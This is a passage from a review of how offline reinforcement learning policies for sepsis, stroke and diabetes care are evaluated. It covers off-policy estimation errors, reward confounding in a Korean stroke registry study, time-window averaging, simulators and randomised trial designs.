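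The problem was smaller with a reward for survival, where the learned policies generally beat the simple rules. With the SOFA and lactate reward, a policy that imitated doctors won more comparisons than any reinforcement learning policy. Luo and colleagues also found that with both rewards, the largest errors in predicted value were concentrated among high predictions. They concluded that the value model had not properly learned which patients would survive. Besides the extreme weights, this is another reason a large reward at the end of a stay can make a policy hard to evaluate.

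Reinforcement learning looked promising for patients whose early-warning scores fell quickly but unevenly. In this group, CQL had an estimated return of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. However, the group is defined by how scores changed during treatment, so a doctor could not identify its members at the start.

Luo and colleagues recommend that every study include random and other simple policies as baselines. This takes almost no extra work, and it would have exposed the implausible estimates above. Their evidence comes from a single sepsis dataset.

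### Records that put events in the wrong order

An evaluation can also fail because it uses the same distorted records as training. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of summarising records in fixed time windows, as most sepsis systems do. They used a type 1 diabetes simulator, where they could run each trained policy and see how it performed.

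Researchers took the records of a controller that adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. They kept one copy with the original timing, averaged others over two-hour or four-hour windows, and trained programs on each version. The two reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the controller when trained on the original timing, but only matched it or did worse when trained on averaged records. Results were worse with four-hour windows than with two-hour windows.

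Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failure. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for the programs trained on averaged records, though it was reasonably accurate for programs trained on records with the original timing.

Frost and colleagues show how averaging can cause errors in both the program and its evaluation. In one simulated patient, insulin increased sharply after a meal, but the averaged records showed the increase before the meal. Fitted Q-evaluation learned from these altered records, so it repeated the program's mistake. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original time intervals and using a version of reinforcement learning that allows decisions of different lengths.

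They did not test reweighting or the fixed dose levels that most sepsis systems use, so the size of the error may differ in those cases. It would still be sensible to check a sepsis policy against records with the original timing before believing a predicted benefit.

### A gain that depended on the reward

Rhee's stroke study is the most detailed attempt to find out whether an apparent improvement comes from the reward. It used a Korean registry of 129,033 patients from 20 hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The program chose among six options involving antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

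The standard reward depends mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, a measure of disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

reward = −Rankin / 6 − 0.3 · [death] + 0.1 · [Rankin ≤ 1]

The reward also includes a term for changes in the first 24 hours, but that measurement was missing for about 80% of the records. A second version subtracts another 0.2 if the patient gets markedly worse within 72 hours.

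Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from their other characteristics, without information about treatment. It explained 70% of the variation. The corrected reward is

reward = −(Rankin − predicted Rankin) / 6

and is meant to reflect what happened to the patient beyond what their condition already suggested. Rhee tried 14 reward designs in all and focused on six, plus a mixed version used to separate the effects of the two corrections. The table gives the gain over doctors from fitted Q-evaluation.

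| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Corrected Rankin score | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Corrected Rankin score, uncorrected penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Corrected Rankin score and corrected penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Rankin score at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
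| Corrected Rankin score at one year | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The gain of 0.0101 had a p-value of 0.0002, so many researchers would have reported it as a success. After both corrections, the gain was 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291. Even the larger gain was small, amounting to 0.06 of a point per patient if it came entirely from the Rankin score.

The severity of a patient's illness affects both their treatment and their outcome, so a reward based on the raw outcome may credit the policy with differences between patients that existed before treatment. Rhee calls this problem "reward-embedded confounding".

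Rhee also argues that a standard check, the *E-value*, would have missed this. The E-value indicates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. It was a weak check here because Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, so it rises with the precision of the estimate even if the effect stays the same. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems very robust, but the same gain has an E-value of 18 or 302 depending on how many of the 15 test runs count as independent.

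Reweighting was no use as an alternative. Although the program made only two decisions per patient, the effective sample was 94 out of 44,894.

### Why did the gain shrink?

Rhee's explanation is incomplete, because subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment cannot change the true difference between two policies. Both policies start with the same patients, so the subtraction shifts both average returns by the same constant, c:

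(V_new + c) − (V_doctors + c) = V_new − V_doctors

The starting potential in potential-based shaping is harmless because it cancels in the same way. If the estimated gain shrinks, either the estimates were wrong or something else changed.

One possible cause is that the evaluation lacked information on how ill patients were. Suppose a drug has no effect, and patients average a Rankin score of 1 after a mild stroke and 4 after a severe one. Doctors give the drug to 80 of 100 patients with mild strokes and 20 of 100 with severe strokes. Patients on the drug then average 1.6 and the rest 3.4, so in an evaluation that ignores severity, the drug appears to improve scores by 1.8 points. Subtracting each patient's predicted score removes this false benefit. An evaluation that compares patients with strokes of similar severity finds no benefit under either reward.

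Rhee's prediction model used 743 features, while the policy and its evaluation used 421. Some information about severity may have been available only to the prediction model. If so, the problem is ordinary confounding, and a designer could fix it by giving the evaluation the missing features, without changing the reward.

The correction can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the drug in the example lowers the Rankin score by 0.5. The predicted scores already include part of this effect because most mild patients received the drug, so an evaluation that ignores severity would find a benefit of only 0.32 after the correction. Rhee estimated that the stroke correction could have removed at most 27% of a treatment effect. That would have reduced 0.0069 to 0.0050, still above the 0.0033 observed. The estimate concerns statins and assumes that they help all patients equally.

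The prediction could absorb more of the treatment's benefit if the model used information from after treatment began. Rhee describes the model's features as baseline characteristics, but they include the type of stroke, which doctors determine only at discharge. Rhee removed disability at discharge and length of stay from the original set when selecting the 421 features, but doesn't mention doing so for the 743 features. If those measurements stayed in, the prediction was not fixed before treatment, and subtracting it could remove much of the benefit of early treatment.

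The corrected three-month reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a very good recovery, so part of the fall in gain may come from this change of goal. That cannot explain the one-year result, because neither one-year formula includes those terms and the gain still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

The policy itself probably changed too. The effective sample was 0.21% of patients with the standard reward and 2.5% with the corrected one. It tends to shrink as a policy departs from the doctors' choices, so the policy trained on the corrected reward was probably closer to current practice and its outcomes had less room to be better or worse.

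Finally, the estimates seem too unstable to support conclusions about gains this small. Correcting the penalty for early worsening also subtracts only a predicted quantity, yet it moved the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025. That change is nearly as large as the disputed gain, although Rhee's test could not rule out chance (p = 0.279).

A separate analysis of statins supports the same conclusion. Rhee trained one outcome model on patients who received statins and another on those who did not, and the correction cut the estimated benefit by 75%. Missing information is unlikely to explain this reduction, because the models used 719 of the 743 features. Poor model fit is a more likely explanation, since only 4,403 of the 44,974 patients went without statins. Rhee also gives two very different estimates of the uncorrected benefit, equivalent to 0.21 and 0.006 Rankin points, for the same patients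 and the same type of model.

The study is good evidence that a small, statistically significant gain can disappear when a designer changes the reward in a way that should not matter. It is weaker evidence that the reward was faulty or that the policy had no benefit, because the interval around 0.0025 still includes the original 0.0069. A clearer test would keep one policy fixed, include every feature known before treatment in the evaluation, and change only the subtraction.

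The study is a preprint by a single author, who works for the medical AI company JLK. Other researchers would need the registry's approval to check the patient-level results.

### Six checks

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist for studies that claim a policy improves on doctors:

- Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on values from training alone if they are at least twice as high.
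- Use reweighting only if the effective sample is at least 10% of the patients.
- Estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the gain.
- Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
- Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
- Check whether the result holds across subgroups.

Rhee applied the list to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none of them reported fitted Q-evaluation. The list comes from problems in one registry, and Rhee acknowledges that nobody has validated it elsewhere.

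These checks mostly test whether the estimate is accurate, and a policy with a harmful reward could pass several of them. Suppose a program makes a single decision, and doctors mask the clinical sign in 20% of cases. A policy that always masks it has an effective sample of 20%, well above the limit. Fitted Q-evaluation has enough examples to correctly estimate a high proxy return, and subtracting predicted prognosis changes nothing. An independent measure of health would expose the harm, and clinicians reading individual patients' courses might too, so a checklist for rewards should require both.

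### What simulators can add

A simulator lets researchers compare a policy's estimated performance with its actual performance. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) built one, *EpiCare*, for long-term care, with 16 treatments and diseases whose true state the policy cannot see. They trained policies on records from simulated trials of eight diseases, with 131,072 patients each, and tested five common evaluation methods on another 131,072.

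The estimates were accurate only for the two programs most likely to choose the same treatments as in the records. Weighted importance sampling had typical errors of 2.3 and 4.3 for those two, and 10.7 for CQL, the best program. A method that predicts returns directly was off by 106 for CQL. For comparison, CQL and simple imitation differed by 55 points in one of the diseases. Hargrave and colleagues expect real patients to be harder to predict than their simulated ones, and real trials are far smaller.

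Simulators can also expose a faulty reward if researchers measure harm separately. In EpiCare, DQN earned a higher average return than IQL but caused more adverse events, so anyone who compared only returns would have picked the less safe method.

Simulation can expose a faulty reward only through harms that the simulator can produce. EpiCare's diseases are fictional. The MedGym models of Wang and colleagues imitate real sepsis patients, but each patient received only one course of treatment, so the predicted effects of any other course depend heavily on the equations built into the model. If those equations leave out the kidney damage that high vasopressor doses cause, simulation will not reveal that harm when a reward encourages such doses.

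A useful test would start with a reward that researchers know to be harmful in the simulator. They could train a policy on it, generate records as a hospital would, and see whether their usual checks detect the fault.

### Trials in patients

Frost and colleagues say prospective studies of these systems are scarce, which they consider one reason researchers underestimate the risks of unfamiliar patient states. A hospital can start by running the program alongside normal care and recording what it would have recommended, without changing anyone's treatment. This would reveal implausible doses and errors in live data, but not how those doses would affect patients.

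A randomised trial can test the reward only if its end point is something other than the reward. If designers rewarded a lower SOFA score and the trial also used SOFA as its end point, the end point would have the same faults as the reward. Survival, or independence some months later, would be a better end point.

Such a trial is feasible if the benefits are as large as predicted. The most optimistic estimate for one early sepsis policy was a fall in hospital mortality from 13.7% to 10.1%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 1,300 patients in each group. If the true fall were one percentage point, it would need about 18,000 in each group.

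Trials can also produce better records for training and evaluation. In a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, researchers randomise patients again at each decision, so the probability of every treatment is known and unrecorded severity does not influence which treatment a patient receives. Doctors could restrict the options to treatments they consider acceptable for the patient.

Hargrave and colleagues simulated this design for one of their modelled diseases. DQN reached a return of 77.0 after training on the randomised records and −59.6 after training on records of standard care. Across their tests, the first program to beat standard care needed 2,048 simulated patients, and the largest real trial of this type had 2,876. A sparse or noisy reward could considerably raise the number of patients needed.
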